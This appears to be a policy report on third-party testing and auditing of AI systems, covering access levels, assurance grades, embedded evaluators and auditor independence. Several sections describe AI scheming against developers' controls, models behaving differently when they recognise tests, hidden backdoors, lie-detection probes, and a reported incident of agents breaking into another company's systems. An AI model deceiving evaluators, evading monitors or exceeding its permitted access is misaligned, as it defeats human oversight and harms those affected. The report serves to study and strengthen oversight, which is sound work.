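# Third-party testing and auditing of AI systems: methods and recommendations for policymakers

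## What third-party testing and auditing of AI is

Third-party assessment of artificial intelligence (AI) is an examination of an AI system, or the company behind it, by a person or organization that neither built the system nor is buying it. The assessor may test the system, read the company's records, question its staff, gather users' experiences, and ask specialists to interpret the evidence. Regulators, investors, insurers and customers rely on the results because they cannot check the company's statements themselves. The systems assessed range from narrow tools, such as software that ranks job applicants, to frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

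Other industries have had outside checks for decades. Accountants audit company books, and independent laboratories test food and household appliances. AI still gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than any of these, according to the proposal *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026).

### Evaluation, audit and certification

If a company sells schools a chatbot for homework help, testing by its own staff before release is first-party assessment. Testing by a school district before it signs a contract is second-party assessment, because the buyer is checking a supplier. A university team or a government institute with no part in the sale would be a third party. These labels depend on the tester's relationship to the company rather than on how skilled the tester is, so the same university team would stop being a third party if the company hired it to help design the product.

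An evaluation is a measurement. For example, a university team might send a chatbot 2,000 messages in the style of a distressed thirteen-year-old and count how often it suggests contacting an adult or a helpline. The team would report that rate and the test conditions, without giving the chatbot a pass or fail.

An audit checks whether a claim is true or a rule is being followed, and reports a conclusion. If the company tells schools that the chatbot always refers such pupils to help, and that it deletes conversations after thirty days, an auditor has two claims to check. The 2,000 messages provide evidence about the first. To check the second, the auditor needs server logs and probably needs to interview the engineer who runs the deletion job.

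Certification adds a published standard and a body that issues a mark, so a head teacher, for example, can rely on the mark without reading the evidence. Someone must also be able to withdraw the mark when the company replaces the model.

Certification has not been possible for frontier models. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before it took its present name in February 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute judged the science "too nascent" to give confident assurance that a system is safe. In September 2026, Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that there was still no standard for what a rigorous audit involves.

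The difference between an evaluation and an audit matters in practice because companies gain from calling an evaluation an audit. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, worked with early versions of GPT-4 and Claude and then asked people not to call the work an audit. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explains that a non-disclosure agreement covered everything, that METR had no right or duty to tell outsiders what it found, that nobody formally expected the findings to affect release decisions, and that METR lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation.

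### Four sources of evidence

Tests of the system are the most familiar source of evidence. The AI Security Institute runs automated question sets, multi-step tasks in which the model acts with software tools, red teaming (experts trying to make the system fail or cause harm), and studies comparing people who use the model with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. Tests show behaviour directly, but only the behaviour they provoke. In August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, reported that frontier models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. According to Krywko, the effects were small on average, and models answered more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company. A school chatbot might likewise do better with an obvious tester than with a pupil.

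Inspecting the company's records and talking to its staff can show what tests cannot, such as whether anyone reads the chatbot's alerts at two in the morning. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined part of a February 2026 risk report by Anthropic, the maker of Claude. The reviewers drew on five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. But Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around thirty AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents are as useless as none and that auditors primarily need access to people.

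People affected by an AI system can report harms that neither the company nor the auditor thought to look for. Brundage and colleagues list user complaints, bug reports and letters from civil society among the material an auditor should see, and they name emotional dependence on chatbots as a risk that arises only in use. They also checked their list of risks against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public log of harms. Complaints are good evidence that a harm exists but weak evidence of how common it is, since many pupils who get bad advice will never report it.

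Auditors need expert judgement to draw conclusions from the other three sources. For example, a model that scores well on questions about pathogens may be able to help someone build a weapon, or may only be able to recall facts about microbiology, and a biologist has to judge which of these the test measures. Specialists also write the marking schemes for automated tests and score sample answers, which evaluators use to calibrate the automatic grader. Competent experts can interpret the same evidence differently, so an audit that relies on their judgement should report how they reached it.

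### Who does the work, and who pays

Taxpayers fund the government institutes, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both of which have tested models before release. Government bodies have an advantage in national security testing because they can draw on classified knowledge about weapons and hostile actors. Brundage and colleagues see their main weakness as recruiting and keeping enough specialists to match the industry's pace.

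Non-profit testers differ in how they are funded and in whether they remain non-profits. METR is funded mainly by donations from foundations and individuals, with some money from the UK institute and a small contract with the European AI Office. It takes no funding from AI companies and no donations from frontier companies' employees. It does accept large amounts of free model use from the companies it assesses, which has monetary value and which the companies could withdraw. Apollo Research, known for testing whether models deceive their overseers, began on philanthropic support, including a $2,178,700 grant recorded in Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research General Support*. In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a business with a stated social purpose, citing growing demand for its evaluations. It was also setting up a team to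 sell safety products.

Donor funding does not guarantee trust either. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics had attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that prioritizes AI risk.

Accounting, consulting and security firms normally bill the company they examine. The largest such arrangement in AI dates from September 2026, when Anthropic engaged the consultancy Accenture to place evaluators inside the company. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026), each firm said it expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and that Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government money would be better but that neither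 yet exists. Stanciuc also pointed out that Accenture was already the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, so each company pays the other.

Academics work on university salaries and research grants, and journalists on their outlets' budgets. Neither group usually needs the company's permission to begin, but working without it limits most of them to what an ordinary user sees.

### The case for outsiders

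A developer that assesses its own system is judging a product it wants to sell. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their questions or sign off early so a launch can go ahead. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a case where too much self-certification let commercial pressure override safety.

Even a perfectly honest developer may lack the expertise to test its models well. It may employ many machine-learning engineers but nobody who knows how a virus laboratory works, or how a thirteen-year-old talks about self-harm. Close-knit teams also stop questioning shared assumptions. There is some evidence that outsiders help. The British and American institutes found safety problems in unreleased models, which the developers fixed before release.

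Confidentiality is another reason, besides bias and ignorance, to use outside evaluators. A company cannot publish all its evidence for anyone to check, because a full description of a model's safeguards would also show people how to break them, and details of training are trade secrets. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives this as the reason for showing outside evaluators material the company will not publish and having them report evidence and reasoned conclusions. The public then has to trust the evaluator instead of the company, which is an improvement only if the evaluator is competent and free to disagree.

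Governments could in principle do all of this testing and auditing themselves. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision, partly because of staffing and speed, and partly to keep power over AI from concentrating in one institution. Policymakers should know that several of them work for organisations that would carry out or sell such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and the testing company UL Solutions, although this does not refute their argument.

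### The developers' reply

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, argues in *Third-Party Assessments* (4 August 2025) that outside assessments "can complement – but do not replace" a company's internal safety processes and governance. It says that internal teams know their systems best, that few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure work, and that without technical standards, different assessors' results are hard to compare.

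The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three jobs that outsiders do:

- Confirmation checks the developer's own assessment. Outsiders re-run its tests, review whether the tests measure what they should, or trace the reasoning from the results to the decision to release.
- Robustness work applies the outsiders' own methods to the same safety claims, including attacks on the safeguards.
- Supplementation lends the developer specialists or extra hands to build tests for its internal use.

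When a company reports that outsiders tested a model, readers should find out which of these took place. Supplementation can greatly improve the developer's testing, but it does not verify anyone's claims, as the Forum more or less acknowledges.

Brundage and colleagues agree with the Forum that auditing complements internal safety work and does not replace it, but the two disagree about how much control developers should have over it. In the Forum's account, developers bring in assessors where appropriate, at a time and depth that suit the test, and give them the minimum information necessary. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and to examine the whole company, including models that it uses only internally.

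Developers have since voluntarily given auditors more access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that even this access is insufficient unless assessors also work inside the developer, because some of the worst risks arise during internal use, long before release. Anthropic began giving a METR team access like an employee's in October 2026, and OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the terms fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

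### How far inside the assessor can see

With black-box access, an assessor sends the model inputs and reads its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal values. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of log-probabilities, which express how likely the model is to produce each possible next word. White-box access opens the full internals, including the weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and lets the assessor fine-tune the model (train it further).

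Extra access can help assessors find dangerous behavior that they might miss by only asking questions. Suppose the school chatbot gives a dangerous answer to a certain question once in 1,000 tries. An assessor who asks 1,000 times has a chance of 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%, of never seeing it. Reducing that chance to 5% takes roughly 3,000 tries for this one question. An assessor who can read the model's probabilities may see after a single query that the dangerous answer's opening words are a possible output. An assessor who can fine-tune the model can also train away its refusals and test what it is able to do without them.

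*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit, because it yields concrete evidence about the actual system and works regardless of the system's internal design. Bucknall, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that serious audits also need white-box access and "outside-the-box" access, meaning documents, code and the results of internal tests. These positions are compatible, since the minimum for any audit can fall short of what a rigorous one needs. As of December 2025, most assessors of frontier models had only black-box access, according to Brundage and colleagues. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK institute also had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Developers have some reason to be cautious about giving more access, because log-probabilities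 can help a rival work out a model's size and design, and an assessor with a stripped-down model could leak or misuse it.

Sources define black-box, grey-box and white-box access differently. Brundage and colleagues count a model's written-out reasoning as grey-box material, while Charnock and colleagues allow it under black-box access. Sources also differ on whether white-box access includes the training data. A contract should therefore list each item the auditor can access.

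### The order of an audit

For the school chatbot, a full audit would run roughly as follows.

1. The auditor and whoever commissions the work fix the question, the standard to judge against, and how much confidence the answer needs. Brundage and colleagues propose four grades for this, called AI Assurance Levels.
2. They work out what access and how much time the question requires, and get the company's agreement in writing.
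3. They settle who pays, disclose conflicts of interest, and establish the auditor's right to publish.
4. The auditor tests the chatbot, both for what it can do and for whether its safeguards hold.
5. The auditor reads the company's records and interviews its staff.
6. Pupils, parents and teachers describe what happens in use.
7. Specialists, here perhaps child psychologists, judge what the evidence amounts to.
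8. The auditor drafts a report, lets the company correct factual errors but not conclusions, and publishes the findings with the conditions under which they stay valid.
9. Schools, the company and legislators receive recommendations that each of them can act on, which may include a change in the law.

In practice, auditors return to earlier steps. An engineer's remark in an interview can lead them to run a new test, and they may have to start over if the developer releases a new model under the same product name.

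## Setting the question and the access it requires

An auditor cannot begin with the question "Is this system safe?", because no test result would settle it. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), calling a model "safer than its predecessor" means that it scored better on a set of tests that someone built. A reader who does not know which tests were used cannot dispute the claim. The auditor and whoever commissions the audit therefore have to replace that question with a claim that obtainable evidence could disprove, which then determines what the auditor needs to see.

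### From a vague aim to a refutable claim

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building audits around the developer's safety claims, with evaluators trying to verify or falsify each one. Apollo wrote the design for evaluators who work inside an AI company and look for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers in pursuit of goals they did not intend.

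People have used "scheming" for many different behaviours, so a company could announce that its model does not scheme and mean almost anything. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) narrows the word to one question: do models ever try to subvert the mechanisms that align and control them or their successors? Apollo then lists four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence:

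1. Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert.
2. Strong tests and red teaming suggest that the model has no tendency to subvert.
3. No model attempted subversion while the company was using it internally.
4. Subversive reasoning would be detected.

Specific evidence could refute each of these claims. A training exercise in which the model scored higher after disabling a monitor would count against the first. One reproducible attempt during testing would count against the second, and one logged attempt during staff use would refute the third. For the fourth, the auditor can plant transcripts containing subversive reasoning and count how many the company's monitors miss.

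The third claim depends on the fourth. If the monitors miss half of the planted transcripts, an empty incident log is poor evidence that nothing happened. Even with good monitors, an auditor can refute "never attempted" with a single case but can't fully confirm it. At most, they can report what share of the records they searched and how often their method catches an attempt when there is one.

Small changes in the wording of these claims matter. In October 2026 Apollo's fourth claim was that subversive reasoning "would be detected". *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) sets out the plan for Apollo's work at OpenAI, where the question is whether such reasoning would be "detectable". If a company's monitors read one transcript in a hundred, and the reasoning in every transcript is obvious to anyone who reads it, the November version ("detectable") is true and the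 October version ("would be detected") is false. OpenAI's wording of the second claim, which Mowshowitz quotes, is that strong tests "do not elicit subversion". An auditor can settle that claim from the test results, but those results can only support Apollo's original claim, which is about the model's tendencies.

The claim also has to specify the system it covers. OpenAI points out that a modern model works inside a "harness", the surrounding software that gives it tools and keeps track of its work, and that changing the harness can change the results. Two auditors could therefore test the same model in different harnesses and disagree in good faith.

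The same approach works for the school chatbot. "Pupils in distress get help" could become "When a message in the style of a thirteen-year-old mentions self-harm, the version on sale this term gives a helpline number in its first reply at least 98% of the time." An auditor can test that with black-box access. Someone may object that 98% is too low or that the first reply is the wrong one to check, and it is much better to have that argument before testing begins.

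### The company's claims or an outside standard

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify a company's claims, then judge its systems and practices against its own safety policies, the applicable regulations and the industry's best practice. The audit would cover four areas of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI.

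An audit that checks the company's own claims can start before any standard exists, and the company has little reason to object that the criteria are unfair. But the company chooses those claims. A developer that promises very little will pass easily, while a more ambitious competitor may fail, and a reader comparing the two reports could wrongly conclude that the first developer is safer. The company can also leave out the risk that matters most.

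An outside standard makes it possible to compare companies and covers subjects they would rather avoid. As of 2026, however, the standards for frontier models lack detail. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, for example, calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but leaves much of that term undefined. A narrow tool is easier to judge because a law can prescribe a calculation.

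Apollo's four claims are somewhere in between. The developer has to assert them and supply the evidence, but Apollo chose them. For frontier models, this seems to me the most useful arrangement while there are no standards, because the public also learns something when a developer declines to make one of the claims.

### How much confidence the answer needs

An auditor can check the same claim quickly or very thoroughly. Brundage and colleagues propose four grades, the AI Assurance Levels (AALs), to show how far a reader can rely on the result. The grade describes confidence in the auditor's conclusion, not the company's safety, so a high-grade audit could conclude that a company's safeguards are very poor.

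| Grade | Time | What the auditor sees | Who audits, and on what terms | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an interface, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents; key staff | One organisation or small team that discloses conflicts of interest | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals; samples of training logs; safety and decision records; past incidents; staff in several departments | Accredited organisations with varied income, cooling-off periods and published terms | $1 million or more |
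| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full internals of every model; training data; any process or decision; continuous monitoring | Several accredited auditors, paid by someone other than the company; an oversight body sees unredacted reports | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; checks on the hardware itself; short-notice inspections | Independently selected teams, probably with government involvement | Several million dollars a year |

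At AAL-1, the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. The audit can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps between the company's policies and its documents. It will miss abilities that take skill to elicit, and anything the company hides. Brundage and colleagues concede that some other industries would not call this an audit at all.

An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on evidence they gather directly. They re-run a sample of the company's internal tests, check that the model they are examining is the one customers get, and ask staff how they make decisions in practice. These checks can expose sloppiness and cherry-picked results, but the audit's conclusions still depend on the sampled areas being typical and on nobody actively deceiving the auditor.

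AAL-3 drops most of that trust and should catch most concealment, including undisclosed large training runs. AAL-4 assumes a well-resourced company that is trying to cheat. Brundage and colleagues took the idea for AAL-4 partly from arms control, and they suggest that an agreement between the United States and China on AI safety might need this level.

They recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for frontier AI because it matches the best existing practice and auditors can do it now. They recommend AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art. An audit that spends a few weeks on one system reveals little about the company as a whole, whereas AAL-2 also covers the company's wider practices and relies less on what the company says about itself. In January 2026, they judged that neither of the grades above AAL-2 was yet technically or organisationally feasible.

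These arguments are about what auditors can do soon and don't show that AAL-2 is enough. Brundage and colleagues say that higher grades suit cases where companies have strong incentives to cut corners, which describes the leading developers fairly well. They also call their cost estimates very uncertain. AAL-2 requires accredited auditors, but they list creating an accreditation programme as a next step. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026. Apollo's four months at OpenAI meet the time requirement, but the work covers one kind of risk rather than the company's general practices.

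### What each kind of access lets an auditor conclude

Charnock and colleagues separate three things that people tend to lump together as "access": access to the model, information about the model, and time.

An auditor with black-box access can show that a model is capable of something dangerous with one good demonstration, but showing that it is incapable is much harder. A model's failure at a task may reflect its safeguards rather than a lack of ability, so it is stronger evidence if the auditor tests a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, with the safety filters switched off. Even then, the result depends heavily on how well the auditor prompts the model. Black-box methods have also proved unreliable at finding backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers).

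Grey-box access makes negative findings stronger, since log-probabilities can reveal rare answers that sampling would miss. Charnock and colleagues also count ordinary fine-tuning on the auditor's own data as grey-box access. This fine-tuning gives a more reliable upper limit on what the model could do if someone misused it. With white-box access, the auditor can look for signs of dishonesty in the model's internal activity, or alter that activity and see whether hidden behaviour appears. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed commercial model.

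Information about the model helps the auditor interpret results:

- Details of the training data suggest which dangerous subjects the model may have learned.
- The system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) helps the auditor tell whether the model could not answer or was under orders not to.
- The company's full internal test reports can reveal misleading results, such as scores that the company measured only with the safeguards on.
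- Details of the safeguards show the auditor where to look for gaps.

Companies can disclose each of these in more or less depth. In one shallow disclosure, OpenAI attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. This was better than nothing, but it did not let METR check how OpenAI had run its tests.

Auditors with too little time cannot make full use of their other access. In one to three weeks, evaluators can usually find only obvious weaknesses, using tools they already have. The EU code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, which gives evaluators time to design a test, fix any faults and run it again. Outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4, about a quarter of that time.

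Charnock and colleagues combine model access, information and time into three access levels, which are different from the assurance levels. Access Level 1 consists of black-box access, minimal information and at least 20 business days, and might suit a minor update. Access Level 2 adds log-probabilities, fine-tuning and details of the company's test methods, and might suit a model significantly more capable than the last. Access Level 3 gives full access to the model's internals and the complete internal reports, for cases where the decision to release depends on the result. They match these levels to the EU code's terms "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative", but acknowledge that the code can be read in other ways. They think developers could already offer Access Level 2.

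RUSI, a British defence think tank, has produced a matrix that maps kinds of access to the security risks they bring. A company that refuses one kind of access may offer another instead, which Charnock and colleagues think can work to some extent. For example, an auditor with little time can use log-probabilities to get statistically solid results from fewer samples. But they argue that one kind of access cannot fully replace another, because some backdoors are very hard to find from outside, even with the entire training dataset.

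### Measuring what access is worth

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested such trades by simulating auditors with different amounts of three resources: access to the model's internals, queries, and computing power. Each simulated auditor was a "probe", a small neural network that learned to do one audit task from examples with known answers. The researchers measured computing power by the number of adjustable values (parameters) in the probe.

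| Task | Models audited | Access, from least to most | Queries | Probe size (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | Yes/no prediction, raw score, then three hidden layers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
| Detect manipulated answers | 1,500 small classifiers | Yes/no prediction, raw score, then three hidden layers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 |
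| Detect lies | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B | Reply text, word probabilities, then hidden layers at six depths | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

A hidden layer is a stage of calculation between a model's input and output. The researchers opened the layers one at a time, starting with the one nearest the output. They ran every combination of resources 64 times with different random starting conditions.

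The fairness gap is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. If a hiring tool accepts 60% of one group and 45% of another, the gap is 0.15. Larger probes reduced the average error in the estimated gap by 0.02 to 0.10. With probes of at least 10,000 parameters, more queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is calculated from the model's outputs, so an auditor who can see the outputs mostly needs more of them.

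In the manipulation test, a dishonest developer receives a query and returns the model's response to a different input, chosen to be similar but to get the opposite answer. A probe's score is the chance that it rates a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes given only the yes/no prediction stayed at about 0.5, however many queries or parameters they had. On average, the model's raw score added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the first layer 0.05. The first layer is nearest the input, so it probably keeps traces of what the model actually received. There was little further benefit from using more than about 100 queries per model or from enlarging any but the very smallest probes.

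In this set-up, the developer swaps the input but hands over the genuine internal values for the swapped input. A developer who also forged the internal values would be harder to catch. But real auditors could also use methods other than probes, such as sending the same job applications through an ordinary customer's account and comparing the answers.

**Lies.** The language models judged whether statements were true or false, sometimes under instructions to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and misjudged a statement that it judged correctly without those instructions. The probe was given the question and the reply but not the instructions. On the same scale as before, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Increasing the number of transcripts from 100 to 3,000 added about 0.17 without hidden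 layers and 0.06 with them. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

The benefit of full access differed a lot between models. Probes using only the reply text scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma, and full access raised those scores by 0.21 and 0.08 respectively. If policymakers based an access rule on tests of Gemma, they would underestimate the access that auditors of Mistral need.

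#### Trading one resource for another

Goyal and colleagues present the results as level curves. Each curve joins combinations of resources that give equally good audits, much as a contour line on a map joins places of equal height. On a chart with the number of queries on the horizontal axis and depth of access on the vertical axis, a curve that slopes down from "few queries, deep access" to "many queries, shallow access" means the auditor can trade one resource for the other. The slope shows how many extra queries make up for a given loss of access. If the curve is vertical, more access does not improve the audit.

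In lie detection, thirty times as much data did not quite make up for lacking access to one hidden layer. An auditor with one hidden layer and 100 transcripts scored 0.92 on average, while an auditor with no hidden layers and 3,000 transcripts scored 0.90. With one layer and 3,000 transcripts, the score was 0.98. For Mistral, however, more data could replace the missing layers. In manipulation detection, no number of queries could make up for seeing only yes/no predictions.

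This partly supports the view of Charnock and colleagues that one kind of access cannot replace another, but whether it can depends on the task. Given the fairness result, if the vendor of a hiring tool refuses to open the model, the auditor can ask for many more queries instead and lose little. Goyal and colleagues recommend that auditing rules specify the access, data and computing power required for each purpose, rather than access alone.

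#### How far the results carry

The fairness and manipulation tasks used tiny five-input classifiers and artificial data, so their exact numbers will not apply to a commercial product. The finding that fairness audits need little access will probably hold up better than the other findings, because the reason for it does not depend on the model's size.

A more serious limit is that the researchers already knew the true answers, which they needed to train and score the probes. They also needed every level of access so that they could compare the levels. Real audits are needed because no outsider knows which replies are lies, so an auditor would have to train a detector on known lies and hope that it works on others.

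Goyal and colleagues tested how well that works and got poor results. With full access and the most data, probes averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on but 0.67 on new kinds. In one new setting, where a model under pressure picked a different answer from the one it gives in neutral conditions, the probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing. More data often made performance on new kinds of lie slightly worse, and more access sometimes did too, plausibly because the probes had learned the peculiarities of their training examples. A high accuracy figure for a lie detector is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which lies it was tested on.

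The level curves also show the best of the 64 runs on the test data, which somewhat overstates what a working auditor could achieve, since an auditor could not choose the best run that way. But better methods than these probes might achieve more with the same resources. The experiment did not cover fine-tuning, company documents or staff interviews, so a negotiator cannot use it to judge their value.

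### When to test

Until recently, most outside evaluators received a nearly finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research points out that this is too late to catch harm during internal use, such as a model interfering with the training of its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the controls around the model, including whether the company's monitors cover every place the model runs. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Apollo Research warns that a model able to deceive could behave well under evaluation and differently afterwards, which makes evidence from outputs alone less valuable.

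OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo argues that tests of the final version could not have caught this incident because the problem arose much earlier in development.

Earlier testing requires different material. Apollo Research proposes "training-run assessments", in which outsiders examine versions of the model saved during training, the tasks it was trained on, the rewards it received, and how the developer responded to warning signs. They might find, for example, that halfway through training the model began to mention being tested, which tests of the finished model might not reveal. METR's agreement with OpenAI covers this kind of work on the company's largest reinforcement learning (training by reward) run to date.

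GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Assessment would start with how the company monitors its internal AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 people, calls for evaluators to have the same access as senior employees doing comparable work, with exceptions for sensitive data about customers and other third parties. OpenAI's assessors receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". For the first stage of Apollo's work, these include "selected" models and training checkpoints, so it matters a good deal who selects them.

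Testing early requires a lot from both the evaluator and the developer. Apollo is committing six people for four months, or two person-years, to one question at one company. The developer has to protect unreleased models from leaks, perhaps delay a launch, and provide staff who can explain its systems. Goyal and colleagues also note that a small group of embedded evaluators sees more than a larger body of outside auditors, who are more independent.

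Early findings also go out of date. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model can change significantly even during a 20-day evaluation, so a clean result halfway through training does not cover the version that customers receive. The school chatbot's harm happens in conversations with pupils, so a tight budget is better spent on testing the released product and retesting it whenever the company changes the model. When a frontier developer's own staff rely on unreleased models, testing has to begin during training.

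### How a badly set question shows in the report

An audit's conclusion is uninformative if no result could have contradicted it. "The model demonstrated robust safety performance" would fit almost any set of scores. Brundage and colleagues give a more specific example of an AAL-1 conclusion, in which auditors evaluated a system through the model's interface for three weeks and found no evidence that it could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. This tells the reader how long the auditors tested the system, what access they used and which capability they looked for. If someone later gets such help from the system, they will have shown where the audit fell short.

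In other reports, the auditor asks a reasonable question but answers a bigger one. An auditor who spent three weeks querying one model has no basis for calling the company's safety culture strong. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, which means treating a part as if it were the whole. A reader can catch it by comparing the conclusion with the report's list of what the auditor had access to. The absence of such a list is itself a bad sign.

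Readers should interpret "We found no evidence of harm" with particular care. They should check how many attempts the auditor made, whether the safeguards were on, and whether the method would have found the harm if it had been there. An auditor can test the method by planting known failures, and finding nineteen out of twenty would support the claim. Without such a test, the auditor may have found no harm because the method was poor.

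Finally, precise questions may still leave out what the public most wants to know. This often happens when the company agrees the list in advance. In the Hugging Face investigation, for example, the outside researchers had seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved. Even if everything in such a report is accurate, readers can see what is missing only if the auditor also publishes the questions that went unanswered, as Apollo has said it will do in its reports on OpenAI.

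## Keeping the auditor independent of the company

A company can influence an outside auditor without asking for a false report. It may choose which auditor to admit, pay for the audit, narrow the questions, watch the auditor at work, remove parts of the report, and decide whether to offer more work afterwards. This can put pressure on the auditor even when everyone involved means well. The best evidence on how much this pressure matters, and on what reduces it, comes from a study of factory pollution in India.

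### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The state of Gujarat requires many polluting factories to have a private auditor measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. Under the usual system, each factory chose its auditor and paid the fee. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, spent two years testing a different system with the regulator's help. They left 240 factories under the usual rules and randomly chose 233 for new ones:

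- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central pool paid each auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements and a modest profit.
- Independent engineers re-measured a random sample of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the usual rules, the auditors' readings clustered suspiciously just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot), whereas the engineers' measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to pass a factory that was actually over the limit. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so better auditors alone don't explain the improvement.

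The factories' average emissions then fell by a modest 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely emissions vary between factories). Most of the drop came from the worst polluters, who presumably had the most to fear from an honest report.

The researchers changed all the rules at once, so nobody can tell from this trial how much each one contributed. A government that adopts pooled payment but still lets companies choose their auditors can't cite the Gujarat trial as evidence that its policy will work.

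### What carries over to AI

AI auditors face the same incentive. Gujarat's auditors had professional credentials and a duty to report accurately, but they still tended to report what suited their clients. Many evaluators at today's small AI non-profits may have taken the job because they worry about AI, which would give them a motive to find problems. This is less likely to be true at large commercial firms, which will probably do more of this work as demand grows.

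Re-checking carries over to AI only in part. An engineer can measure a chimney's emissions again and compare the result with the auditor's. A second team can also re-run a test on the same saved version of a model, or recalculate how often a hiring tool selects women. But no instrument can measure whether a model "has no tendency to subvert" its developers, and two competent teams may disagree about it. Docking auditors' pay for such disagreements would encourage them to agree with each other. Re-checks should therefore cover measurements, not judgements. They also require giving a second team the same sensitive access as the first, a drawback that did not arise in Gujarat.

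Random assignment requires many auditors who can do the same work. Only a few companies build frontier models, and the evaluators of those models specialise, so a random draw could send experts on deception to assess a biological risk. The draw would have to be limited to organisations qualified for the question, and for some questions there may be only one or two. Hiring tools are much more like Gujarat's factories, because there are many products and much of the audit is routine calculation. A government that wants to try random assignment in AI should probably start with hiring tools.

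Gujarat also had a regulator that received every report and could close a factory. Unless a law requires the audit, an AI company can turn away an auditor it did not choose. Much of the evidence about a frontier model is also a trade secret, unlike a factory's emissions.

### Choosing, paying and rehiring the auditor

According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must approve each member of the Transluce team before a six-week pilot inside the company, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are fair grounds for refusing someone, but a company could also use them to keep out a known critic. An outside body could choose the auditor instead, and let the company object only in writing and on listed grounds. This would take longer, and a company forced to admit someone it distrusts may show them as little as the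 contract allows. It is easier to admit several auditors, so that if one overlooks a problem, another may report it.

Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture both pays Anthropic and receives payment from it, so it fits these criteria poorly.

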